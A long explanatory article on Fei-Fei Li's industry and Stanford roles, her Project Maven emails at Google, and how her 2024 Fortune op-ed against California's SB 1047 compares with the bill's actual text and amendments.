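# Fei-Fei Li's industry roles and her opposition to California's SB 1047

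## Fei-Fei Li's university and industry posts

Fei-Fei Li is a computer scientist at Stanford University and, since November 2026, chief scientist of the chipmaker AMD. Her best-known work is ImageNet, a database of labeled photographs that helped start the current era of AI. Since 2017 she has moved between Stanford and technology companies while also advising governments on AI. In August 2024 she published an op-ed in *Fortune* opposing SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. The bill's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The legislature passed it later that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

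Like the careers of many senior AI researchers, Li's raises the question of how far the public can treat a scientist with industry posts as an independent voice on AI policy. A *conflict of interest* is a stake that could bias a person's judgment, whether or not it does. A researcher who owns part of an AI company therefore has a conflict of interest when she comments on a law that would affect AI companies, even if she would have said the same thing without the shares. The conflict doesn't determine whether her argument is right, but it gives readers a reason to check the argument more closely and to want to know about the stake, so it matters what Li held and when she held it.

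Li began ImageNet, a database of labeled images, in 2007 as an assistant professor at Princeton. Image-recognition programs learn from examples, and the collections available then were small. Her team used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to help label more than 14 million images in some 22,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, the team also ran a yearly recognition contest. A neural network won by a wide margin in 2012, and much of the field turned to deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Gioino (2026), in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*, credits ImageNet with helping to set off the deep learning boom.

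Li had unusual standing with politicians because she had built something the whole field used, and had done so at a university. According to the Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li*, she served on the National AI Research Resource Task Force, which Congress and the White House commissioned. She and the Stanford ethicist Rob Reich met President Joe Biden in San Francisco to discuss how the United States could lead in developing responsible AI, according to Stanford HAI, the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. She joined the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board in August 2023 and briefed the Security Council on AI in December 2024.

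### Stanford, Google and Twitter

Li joined Stanford in 2009 and directed its AI laboratory from 2013 to 2018. She took her first senior industry post while on sabbatical, as a vice president at Google and chief scientist of AI and machine learning at Google Cloud, the division that rents computing power and software to other businesses. Her official Stanford HAI biography, *Fei-Fei Li*, dates the post from January 2017 to September 2018, so she held it and the laboratory directorship together for at least a year.

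At Google, her team worked on products such as AutoML, which lets firms without machine-learning specialists train their own models. In 2018, reporters obtained internal emails in which she discussed Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage. She returned to Stanford that fall.

In 2019 Li founded Stanford HAI with John Etchemendy, a former provost of the university, and the computer scientists Christopher Manning and James Landay. The year and the names come from Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026). Li and Etchemendy became its co-directors. The institute funds research across the university and works directly on policy, running a Congressional Boot Camp on AI for policymakers and publishing the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. It also has an extensive program for corporate affiliates. The co-directorship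 is probably her most important university post for the question of independence, because a legislator who hears from the head of such an institute has reason to expect a scholar's view rather than a company's.

Li kept the co-directorship when she joined Twitter's board in May 2020. A board seat takes far less time than an executive job, though it carries a duty of loyalty to the company. Her term ended on October 27, 2022, when Elon Musk bought Twitter and removed all nine directors.

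### World Labs and its investors

Li went on leave again in January 2024. Her Stanford profile described it as a partial academic leave, through the end of 2025, to work on entrepreneurial ventures. The venture was World Labs, where she became chief executive. She founded it that year with Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall, all specialists in machine learning or computer graphics.

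Li took leave from her professorship but largely kept her position at the institute. In February 2025, Stanford HAI listed her as a professor "(On Leave)" and as co-director, with Landay as an acting co-director. Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*, a profile from late 2024, also describes her as on temporary leave from the computer science department but still overseeing HAI. Li was therefore running a startup and co-leading Stanford's main institute for AI policy while California was debating SB 1047.

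World Labs builds *world models*. Unlike large language models, which learn mostly from text, world models learn from data such as video that shows physical space. They are meant to capture how objects move, such as how a ball bounces. The company's first product, Marble, came out in 2025 and turns text, images, video or a rough layout into a three-dimensional scene that a user can move through. Its successor, Atlas, came out in September 2026 and can build a complete scene from a single picture. Film and game makers can use these scenes directly, and robotics companies can train machines in them.

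In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that World Labs had already raised two rounds of funding at a valuation above $1 billion, with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) among the backers. The report came out about three weeks before the Fortune op-ed, and a16z was campaigning against SB 1047 at the time. In September 2024 World Labs announced it had raised $230 million. The Fortune profile names a16z, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures as the lead investors.

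Li had personal ties to at least two of those three firms. In *Investing in World Labs*, a16z wrote that it had known her for nearly two decades. Radical Ventures described her as one of its Scientific Partners in a note that accompanied Marble's release and introduced her essay *Building Spatially Intelligent AI*. By then, she therefore had a role at a venture firm that had invested in her company. The note doesn't give a start date for the partnership, so it is weak evidence about her position in the summer of 2024.

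World Labs raised a further $1 billion in a much larger round in early 2026. The investors included AMD, its rival Nvidia, the design-software company Autodesk, Emerson Collective and the fund manager Fidelity. AMD's venture arm had first invested in World Labs' Series B, an earlier financing round, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (2026), and the two companies were already working together on running World Labs' models on AMD chips. World Labs' website also lists Intel, Samsung, Cisco, Salesforce and Singapore's state investor Temasek as backers.

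### The sale to AMD

On September 28, 2026, AMD announced that it would buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in its own stock. AMD makes graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train and run AI models. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li's physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion*, reported that Li called AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, a great friend and an early investor. Li said she was selling because, without a dedicated hardware effort, AI would lack efficiency and scale and would stay "trapped in the digital world."

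The deal closed on November 16. According to 凤凰网's *李飞飞正式加入AMD* (2026), a Chinese news report, World Labs' shareholders received about 14.98 million AMD shares, and the purchase was AMD's second largest, after that of the chip designer Xilinx in 2022. Any stake Li still held in her startup thus became AMD shares. She became an executive vice president and chief scientist at AMD, reporting directly to Su. According to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026), her team continues to develop models and now works with AMD's engineers so that what it learns can influence the design of future chips.

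In its statement on the sale, World Labs (2026) committed itself, with AMD, to an open AI ecosystem that would include "widely accessible open models." The statement does not define the phrase, but in the industry it usually refers to *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output) anyone can download, run and modify. The effect of SB 1047 on such models was among Li's main concerns in 2024. A chip company such as AMD has a commercial reason to share that concern, because everyone who downloads a model needs hardware to run it. Li now has this interest too. But AMD bought World Labs two years after her op-ed appeared, so the purchase is not evidence of why she wrote it. Her relevant stake in August 2024 was in World Labs, with the investors it had then.

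### What academic leave permits

Stanford University's *Policy on Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment* distinguishes conflicts of interest from *conflicts of commitment*, which usually concern how people divide their working hours and can also divide their loyalty to the university. A conflict of commitment arises when outside work exceeds the permitted limit or when the work, paid or unpaid, interferes with a person's obligations to the university.

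Stanford University's *Consulting and Other Outside Professional Activities* limits professors on full-time appointments to 13 days of consulting per academic quarter, or roughly one day a week. A 2015 Stanford summary bases the limit on the principle that faculty owe the university their "primary professional allegiance" and most of their time and intellectual energy.

Running a startup or serving as an executive vice president of AMD takes more than 13 days a quarter, so a professor needs leave to do either job. The 13-day ceiling applies to full-time appointments, and a professor on leave has given up some or all of the duties it protects. Li's months at Google fit this pattern, since she left for a fixed period and then came back. Her partial leave of 2024 and 2025 is harder to assess, because the word "partial" does not indicate how much of her Stanford work continued.

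A professor who takes two years' leave from teaching to run a company resolves the conflict over her time, but not the other kind of conflict. Her shares can bias her judgment as much during the leave as they would without it, and she keeps her title, so she can still speak in public as a Stanford professor. Readers of her policy articles therefore still need to know about the company. Universities do have some good reasons to allow the leave. AI researchers learn things in companies that they could not learn on campus, and a tenured chair gives them a position to return to if they fall out with an employer or an investor.

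Li's present position at Stanford is less clear than her earlier ones. Her profile listed her leave as ending at the close of 2025, but she kept leading World Labs until the sale. In May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with its data science program and put Landay in sole charge. Li kept the titles of founding director and senior fellow and became co-chair of the institute's advisory council with former Stanford president John Hennessy. She also became Special Advisor on AI to Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin. In Stanford University's *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI's next era* (2026), she described the advisor role as helping the university to "think clearly and act strategically about AI."

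Stanford made those appointments four months before AMD announced the purchase. Stanford, HAI and Li do not appear to have explained publicly how the appointments fit with a senior executive post at a chipmaker, or whether she is on leave again. On November 25, nine days after the deal closed, Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* still listed her as founding director and Sequoia Professor of Computer Science, with no mention of leave, but the page may have been out of date.

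Li advises Levin on research and partnerships across all seven of Stanford's schools, and the merged institute includes Marlowe, the university's high-performance computing cluster. AMD sells chips for such clusters. If Levin were to ask Li about a hardware purchase or a partnership with a chip company, she would have a conflict of interest as defined above, even if her advice were good. There is no evidence that he has done so.

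In July 2026, HAI published a brief on how governments should regulate world models, which it presented as the first policy agenda for the technology. Li wrote it with eight others while she was chief executive of World Labs, which sold world models. On November 23, her HAI biography listed the brief but did not mention World Labs or AMD.

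## The Project Maven emails at Google

In 2018 reporters published emails that Li had written the previous September, when she was chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, on sabbatical from Stanford. Google had just won a contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to pick out objects in video from military drones. Li advised colleagues to keep any mention of AI out of the publicity. The emails are an early record of how she handled a subject on which Google's interests and her own public views could differ.

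### The contract

The Pentagon set up Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, with a memo dated April 26, 2017. According to C4ISRNET (2018), a defense trade publication, Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work wanted the military to benefit from advances in data processing, as technology companies already did. He tied the project to the campaign against the Islamic State. The military's 1,100 drones collected far more imagery than a person could easily interpret, and Maven's software was to label buildings and other objects in it for Air Force analysts. The task was close to Li's research, since researchers had used ImageNet to train programs to recognize objects in photographs.

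People at Google later disagreed bitterly over whether this was weapons work. The software labeled images and did not fire weapons, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the Pentagon wanted help interpreting drone footage so that it could better target bombing strikes.

Google won its part of Project Maven in September 2017 and kept its involvement quiet. It worked through ECS Federal, a Virginia company that held the contract. Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, told colleagues that the terms prevented either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent.

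The size of the deal was also disputed. Diane Greene, chief executive of Google Cloud, later told employees it was worth only $9 million. In a September 2017 email, Black put the total at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, and wrote that spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year" as the program grew. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) treated the $250 million as Google's expected revenue, though Black's wording could also refer to the Pentagon's budget for the whole program. Either way, she saw Maven as a route to larger sales. She linked it directly to the Pentagon's plan to move its data to the cloud, apparently referring to a ten-year, $10 billion contract. She also wrote that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless."

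### The September 2017 exchange

Black, her colleague Scott Frohman from defense sales, Li, and members of the communications team discussed by email whether and how to make the contract public. Google had no press plan for it, and the group agreed that the company should set the "narrative" quickly. Black expected the news to come out eventually, perhaps through a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government records. She asked whether it would be better to release it "on our terms" and suggested that the resulting "buzz" could help Google. But she also wrote that her team would call the next day to "reinforce the need to keep Google under the radar" (The Intercept, 2019). She may have wanted to keep the contract quiet only until Google was ready to discuss it publicly.

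Business Insider, drawing on the *New York Times* report that first published Li's advice to Frohman, quoted her as telling him to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI." She explained that weaponized AI was probably one of the most sensitive topics in the field, if not the most sensitive, and that the story would be "red meat" to journalists looking for ways to damage Google.

Li gave more specific reasons in the longer extracts published by The Intercept. She reminded her colleagues of Elon Musk's comment that month that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. She wrote that she did not know what would happen if the media picked up a theme that Google was "secretly building AI weapons" or technology to enable them. Google Cloud had also spent 2017 promoting the idea of "Democratizing AI," and she and Greene had been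 talking about "Humanistic AI" for business customers. She wanted to be "super careful to protect these very positive images."

In the lines that reporters published, Li was enthusiastic about Google Cloud's role in the project and warned her colleagues only against mentioning the AI. She did not ask them to hide the contract itself. An announcement that followed her advice could still have presented the Pentagon as a new customer for Google's cloud services, but it would have left out the AI, which was the main thing the Pentagon was buying.

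Google never made such an announcement, with or without mentioning AI, and the work went ahead privately. In October 2017 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who helped lead Maven, visited about 50 members of the Google team. A week later a group from Google Cloud went to Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would use the software and start testing it in June 2018. According to an internal timeline, the initial technology involved detection, classification and limited tracking of certain kinds of objects, and the team was considering unspecified "more challenging use-cases."

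### The protest and Li's statement

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed Google's role in March 2018. Greene said at the time that the work was for "non-offensive" purposes, according to BNN Bloomberg (2018). Many employees were not reassured and circulated a letter telling Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company should not be "in the business of war" and asking him to withdraw from the project. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported in early April that the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. By June it had more than 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter asking Google to end the contract and promise not to develop military technology.

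The *New York Times* published Li's advice on May 30 in a long report on the dispute inside the company. In a statement to the newspaper, Li said she believed in "human-centered AI" that benefits people, and that her principles ruled out joining any project "that I think is to weaponize AI." The words "that I think" left open whether she considered Maven such a project.

Two days later, on June 1, Greene told Google Cloud staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. The protest had been growing for almost three months by then, so the timing alone does not show that the emails forced the decision. Google did not promise to refuse other military contracts involving AI.

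Later in June Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In October, according to Fortune (2018), Google dropped its bid for the $10 billion cloud contract, partly because it was not sure the work would fit the principles. It also objected to the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to a single company.

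### Two readings of her advice

Critics can make a serious case against Li from the emails. She was known for arguing that AI should serve people, and did so in a *New York Times* op-ed in early 2018, when Google had already been working on Maven for months. She later summarized the op-ed as saying that AI's effect on the world would depend largely on the motivation behind its development. In the published emails, she did not apply that test to the contract. Her reasons for leaving out any mention of AI all concerned Google's reputation. She did not ask what the Pentagon would do with the labels or what would happen to people on the ground if the software mislabeled something, although few people were better qualified to ask. Her statement of principle came eight months after the emails, when reporters already had them.

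Aaron Pressman, writing in Fortune's daily newsletter on May 30, concluded from the *Times* report that the public probably could not rely on technology companies to police themselves. He pointed to Google's argument that Amazon and Microsoft were already competing for the work. He also cited co-founder Sergey Brin, who had told employees it was better for the world if militaries worked with Google than only with traditional defense contractors. Pressman thought that reasoning could justify almost anything.

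Li's defenders can answer that her colleagues were discussing publicity, so she gave them advice about it. A scientist replying to a question about press coverage does not usually discuss the ethics of war as well. Google described the work as non-offensive, and human analysts would review what the software found, so Li could have sincerely believed that Maven did not weaponize AI. In that case, her statement in May was consistent with her enthusiasm in September, and she worried about stories of secret AI weapons because they would be inaccurate. The contract terms also already restricted press releases, so the secrecy did not start with her. She was right about how people would react, and Business Insider called her warning "prophetic."

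This defense explains how Li could have acted in good faith, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. She wanted to avoid mentioning the AI because she knew people would care about it, but their concern was a reason to tell them. If the work was as harmless as Google said, the company could have described it accurately and defended it. In the published lines she worried about journalists, but much of the pressure on Google came from its own employees, who had learned about the contract without any explanation from the company.

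### What the emails leave open

The most important unknown is whether Li had any say in taking the contract. Greene ran Google Cloud, and Black and Frohman handled defense sales. Li was a vice president and the division's senior AI scientist, so her colleagues may well have consulted her, and her enthusiasm suggests she would have been in favor. But her enthusiasm doesn't show that she had the power to approve or stop the deal. According to The Intercept, Google had recently signed the deal when the emails were sent, so they show how the group planned to present the contract but give little evidence of how Google decided to bid for it.

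Li may also have raised objections that the published emails don't show. Reporters published extracts from one chain, and she may have spoken to Greene in person or written other messages. But the evidence in her favor is limited too, because no published message shows her asking for limits on how the Pentagon could use the software. It is unclear whether her advice had any influence. Google stayed silent about the contract until March 2018, but Black's wish to keep the company "under the radar" would explain that equally well.

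When a journalist at The Intercept requested documents on Google's work for Maven, the Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld them all. It classed them as "critical infrastructure security information," a category that the law defines largely in terms of physical sites, such as those storing explosives or hazardous chemicals. Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that every page had to be withheld. Without the documents, outsiders could not check Google's claim that its work had no lethal purpose or find out how often the software made mistakes.

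### Li's later account

Li returned to this period in her 2023 memoir, *The Worlds I See*. Its opening chapter, *Pins and Needles in D.C.* (Macmillan), begins with her testimony on AI to a House committee on June 26, 2018, less than four weeks after the *Times* published her emails. The chapter does not mention Maven, but Li describes public anger at technology companies and says that her job at Google placed her "well within its epicenter." She was months away from returning to Stanford, but "there was no changing the optics that afternoon."

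She also recalls her concern about "being mistaken for some kind of industry insider." Li apparently still saw herself as an academic visiting the industry, and her return to Stanford that fall supports this. But she was a vice president at Google that day, and the company had a direct interest in how the government regulated and bought AI, so a member of Congress listening to her had good reason to consider her an insider.

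Li also discusses the Pentagon contract in her memoir, *The Worlds I See*. According to a 2023 review in Publishers Weekly, she recalls feeling "awkward" as she tried to reconcile her colleagues' "good intentions" with her worry that AI could lead to "digital authoritarianism." The review wrongly describes the contract as one for facial recognition. Li's account suggests that she had ethical concerns as well as concerns about publicity. However, she published it five years after the dispute, so it is weaker evidence of what she thought in September 2017 than anything she wrote at the time.

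### Google's return to military AI

Google never fully withdrew from Maven. In 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's standard cloud service. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public AI principles.

By 2026 Google was again a major supplier of AI to the US military. Its Gemini models powered GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that had 1.5 million daily users by June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In May, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google had also agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." About a thousand people signed a new protest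 letter, and Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to.

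## Her case against SB 1047, checked against the bill

In a *Fortune* op-ed published on August 6, 2024, shortly before the California Assembly was due to vote on SB 1047, Li predicted that the bill would do the most damage to universities, the public sector and small technology companies. Most of her claims can be checked against the bill, but the version matters because legislators rewrote parts of it in the weeks after she published.

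### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to *covered models*, those whose training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The law firm Foley & Lardner, summarizing the July version, found that no existing model qualified. It put the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, at about half the operations threshold and expected developers to pass it within a year. The bill also applied to companies that did a very large amount of *fine-tuning*, or further training, on an existing covered model.

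The bill was aimed at what it called critical harms. In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), these were:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, in ways that would be a crime if a person did them;
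- other harms of comparable severity.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, make sure it could carry out a *full shutdown*, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for dangerous capabilities and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and add safeguards, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It also had to hire outside auditors and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

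The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. Under the final text, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

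### The amendments and the veto

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions, and the one current when Li wrote was dated July 3. Much of that version's wording came from June amendments, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) set out and explained. The committee removed an exemption that developers could have granted themselves, redefined "full shutdown", and allowed a new state office to adjust the computing thresholds from 2027. The July version kept this structure.

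Wiener announced a larger set of changes on August 15, nine days after the op-ed. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, described them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The main differences from the text that Li was criticizing were these:

| Subject | In force on August 6 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
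| Link between model and harm | Caused or enabled | Caused or *materially* enabled |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, at a cost above $10 million |
| Full shutdown | "A covered model" | "A covered model controlled by a developer" |
| Civil penalties on developers | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| State oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency |

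The Assembly passed the final version on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He then convened a working group to develop a policy framework for the most powerful models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes a later bill by Wiener.

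### Liability for the original developer

Li argued first that SB 1047 would "unduly punish developers and stifle innovation." She wrote that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold both that person and the model's original developer liable. She thought this unfair because no developer, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs," could predict every possible use.

The bill was much narrower than that. To hold a developer liable under it, the attorney general had to show that the developer had broken one of the bill's rules, which concerned critical harms; misuse alone was not enough. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who has founded an AI company, wrote in an open letter to Li that the bill did not require developers to predict every use, only to put "reasonable safeguards" in place against a few extreme outcomes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's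 AI safety bill* (2024) criticized Li's remark about budding coders in particular, since people without enormous computing budgets had essentially no duties under the bill.

Li's objection about modified models had more support. Under the July text, the original developer stayed responsible for a copy that someone else had fine-tuned, as long as the fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10^25 operations, a limit that allowed extensive retraining. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across that whole range, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), yet the company said that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 could begin to change a model's behavior. The committee's remedy was to let the state revise the threshold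 later.

Her concern for small companies also had more basis in the July version of the bill than in the final one. The July version set the threshold for fine-tuning at 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost. That much computing cost around $30 million at the prices Foley & Lardner assumed, but computing gets cheaper every year. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, expected the cost to fall below $10 million by January 2027. A well-funded startup that fine-tuned a covered model could then have acquired a developer's full duties. Wiener removed that possibility after the op-ed by adding a $10 million minimum. Li did not make this argument, though. She wrote as if the bill already threatened people starting out in the field, which it did not.

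### The "kill switch" and open models

Li's second claim was that SB 1047 would "shackle open-source development." She wrote that every model over the threshold would have to include a "kill switch," a mechanism for shutting the program down at any time. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on downloaded models if they feared someone might delete them.

This depends on whether the duty to shut down a model applied to copies on other people's computers. A developer cannot switch off a copy of an open-weight model that someone else has downloaded, so if the duty included those copies, no company could legally release the weights of a covered model. If it applied only to copies under the developer's control, the company would only need to be able to turn off its own machines.

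The June amendment, still in force in August, defined a full shutdown as stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model," and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer." Derivatives included unmodified copies, so a downloaded copy was a derivative outside the developer's control, and the third item did not apply to it. But the second item was not limited to models the developer controlled. Taken literally, it could cover the model wherever it was running.

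Brookings described several of the other statements it examined as plain misrepresentations but found Li's claim "more ambiguous." The limit on derivatives was already in the bill when she wrote, which counts against her, but the unqualified phrase beside it could have caused real confusion.

The narrower reading is still the better one. If "a covered model" already included every downloaded copy, limiting unmodified copies to those the developer controlled would have had little point. The committee also explained that developers would need shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control," and that people who downloaded models could "rest easy" that these would not contain "an immutable kill switch." It added that developers could build the capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model instead of the model itself. Li's op-ed appeared seven weeks after that analysis,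 and she mentioned neither the limit nor the committee's explanation.

In her defense, a company's lawyers would have had reason to worry about the second item, because a court interprets the words of a law before it turns to a committee's account of them. The June 5 version of the bill had covered machines in the custody or control of the developer or of a company operating a computing cluster, with an exception for some licensed copies. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that such exclusions were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret." The committee was trying to simplify the definition when it left the new gap.

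Li's critics described the text as clearer than it was, though Marcus hedged, writing that the requirement did not apply to open models outside the developer's control "as I understand the latest version." The Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, stated the limit as fact and said it was meant to make compliance possible for open-source developers. *Fortune* published his article on August 15 with a note that Wiener's office had facilitated it, so he was probably describing accurately what the bill's author intended. Legislators wrote that intention into the second item only in the final amendments. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text, could then state without qualification that the shutdown requirement did not cover open-weight copies outside the developer's control.

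Li could have found some support for her fear of deletion elsewhere in the July text, which allowed a court to order a covered model deleted as a penalty for breaking the law. Such an order would have bound only the developer, not other people with copies, but it could have ended official downloads and updates. The text also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, including when those customers were running models. Few university groups use that much. Neither provision required a switch inside every large model, and the August amendments removed the explicit reference to deletion.

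### Academic research

Li's third claim was that SB 1047 would "cripple public sector and academic AI research." The bill would have had almost no direct effect on universities, because none was spending anywhere near $100 million on a training run. Li acknowledged later in the article that academic models fell below the threshold.

Her better argument was that the bill could hurt universities without applying to them. Students and researchers study open-weight models that they could never afford to train, so they would suffer if the bill made large companies afraid to release them. House Science Committee Democrats made the same argument about small companies in a published letter to Wiener dated August 7. They wrote that small companies had access to advanced models because bigger companies made them available, and that the "natural response" to liability for other people's misuse would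 be to stop.

The bill would probably have had some effect of this kind. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, fix faults or withdraw the model. A company that has released the weights can't do this for copies already downloaded, yet it would have stayed responsible for most modified versions. According to Brookings, a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Brookings accepted that a jury might find it unreasonable to release a model with dangerous capabilities and no restrictions, which would make open release harder. Since companies usually give open models away, even a modest legal risk could outweigh the benefit to them.

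The likely damage to universities was much smaller than the "death knell" Li predicted. Researchers would have kept every existing open model, because none had reached the threshold, and companies could still have released new ones below it. For larger models, negligence law already required reasonable care, so the bill would have deterred companies only to the extent that it demanded more. It demanded somewhat more in July, when the standard was "reasonable assurance," than after August 15. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener believed the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening open development. One of his two examples, the $10 million threshold, did not exist when Li wrote.

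The remaining disagreement is partly about values. Bengio called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but did not think it good in all circumstances. He cited an open model that people were using to generate child pornography on a massive scale, against the developer's terms of use, and that nobody could now withdraw. He wanted companies to face a serious test before releasing much more capable models. If a model could help someone cause mass casualties, the bill was meant to discourage its release. Li's argument is strongest for large models that are harmless but whose developers cannot easily prove it. She did not estimate how many such models companies would withhold.

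### The threshold, bias and deepfakes

Li wrote that the bill, "most alarmingly," did not address harms such as bias and deepfakes and instead set an arbitrary threshold. She said the threshold covered models that used a certain amount of computing power *or* cost $100 million to train. The bill required both, which made it narrower than she said.

Her criticism of the threshold was reasonable, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded that models trained with more than 10^26 operations might be completely harmless, while a model trained with a tenth as much computing power might someday cause a critical harm. President Biden's executive order on AI had used the same figure for its reporting rules, but the European Union had chosen 10^25. Her objection to the threshold was also the part of her case closest to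 Newsom's reasons for the veto, although he feared that the threshold would miss dangerous models, not that it would restrict innovation, as she did.

She added that universities could fall under the law if governments invested more in public AI. This could have happened only if a university spent over $100 million on a single training run or fine-tuned an existing covered model with more computing than a separate threshold, initially 3 × 10^25 operations. The state office could not lower the $100 million figure, and the same sum would buy a larger model as computing became cheaper. Fine-tuning had no minimum cost until the final amendments, so reaching its threshold would have become cheaper over time. A university that could pay for a $100 million run could probably also afford to test the model.

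Li was right that the bill did not address bias or deepfakes, but this is a weak objection because Wiener wrote it for a different purpose. California could pass other laws on those subjects, and in September 2024 Newsom signed several on AI in elections and entertainment. Li also wrote that SB 1047 failed to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve," but those issues were weapons, cyberattacks and models acting on their own, and her article mentioned none of them.

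### What she wanted instead

Li's alternative was for the government to spend far more on AI in universities and the public sector, which had much less data and computing power than the big companies. She had told President Biden that the country needed a "moonshot mentality" about AI education and research. She also said that she was not against AI regulation, asked for "uniform and well-reasoned rules," and offered to work with Wiener on a new bill.

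SB 1047 already contained a small version of what she was asking for, a public computing cluster called CalCompute. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presented it as a way for startups, researchers and community groups to take part in developing large AI systems. Li did not mention it, which is surprising given that she had served on the federal task force for a national AI research resource. She could reasonably have called it inadequate, because the final bill provided only for a consortium to design the cluster, and even that depended on money from a future state budget.

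Bengio agreed with her about the moonshot but thought it also needed strict safety rules, and that California had to act because Congress was gridlocked. Marcus pointed out that she had offered no concrete proposal for dealing with mass casualties, large cyberattacks or models that committed serious crimes, and without one he preferred the bill to nothing. More computing power for universities might produce better safety research, but it would not require any company to test a model before releasing it.

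## The dispute over her venture backing

*Fortune*'s note with Li's op-ed described her only as "a computer scientist who is widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI.'" Neither the note nor the op-ed mentioned World Labs, which she was running, or its investor a16z, which was campaigning against SB 1047. Her critics called this a failure to disclose a conflict of interest. Their charge combines three questions: whether she had a stake in the bill, whether she disclosed it, and whether it shaped her opinion.

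### The charge

Soon after Newsom's veto, Garrison Lovely, a journalist writing a book on the economics and politics of AI, accused Li in The Guardian of having "parroted" a16z's misleading talking points while "never disclosing that she runs a billion-dollar AI startup backed by the firm." In Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, he argued more generally that the industry did not want regulation or liability. Its insiders could not say so openly, he wrote, so they made other arguments, often against versions of the bill that did not exist.

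*Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, published in Shakeel Hashim's newsletter Transformer, accused Li of "falsely arguing" that SB 1047's shutdown provision would devastate open-source development. It named a16z as the leader of the campaign against the bill but did not connect the firm with her company.

According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, Lovely is an effective altruist, and several of the bill's main backers had ties to that movement. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, republished his Guardian article. This doesn't make him wrong about World Labs, but his connections are relevant to the dispute, as Li's are.

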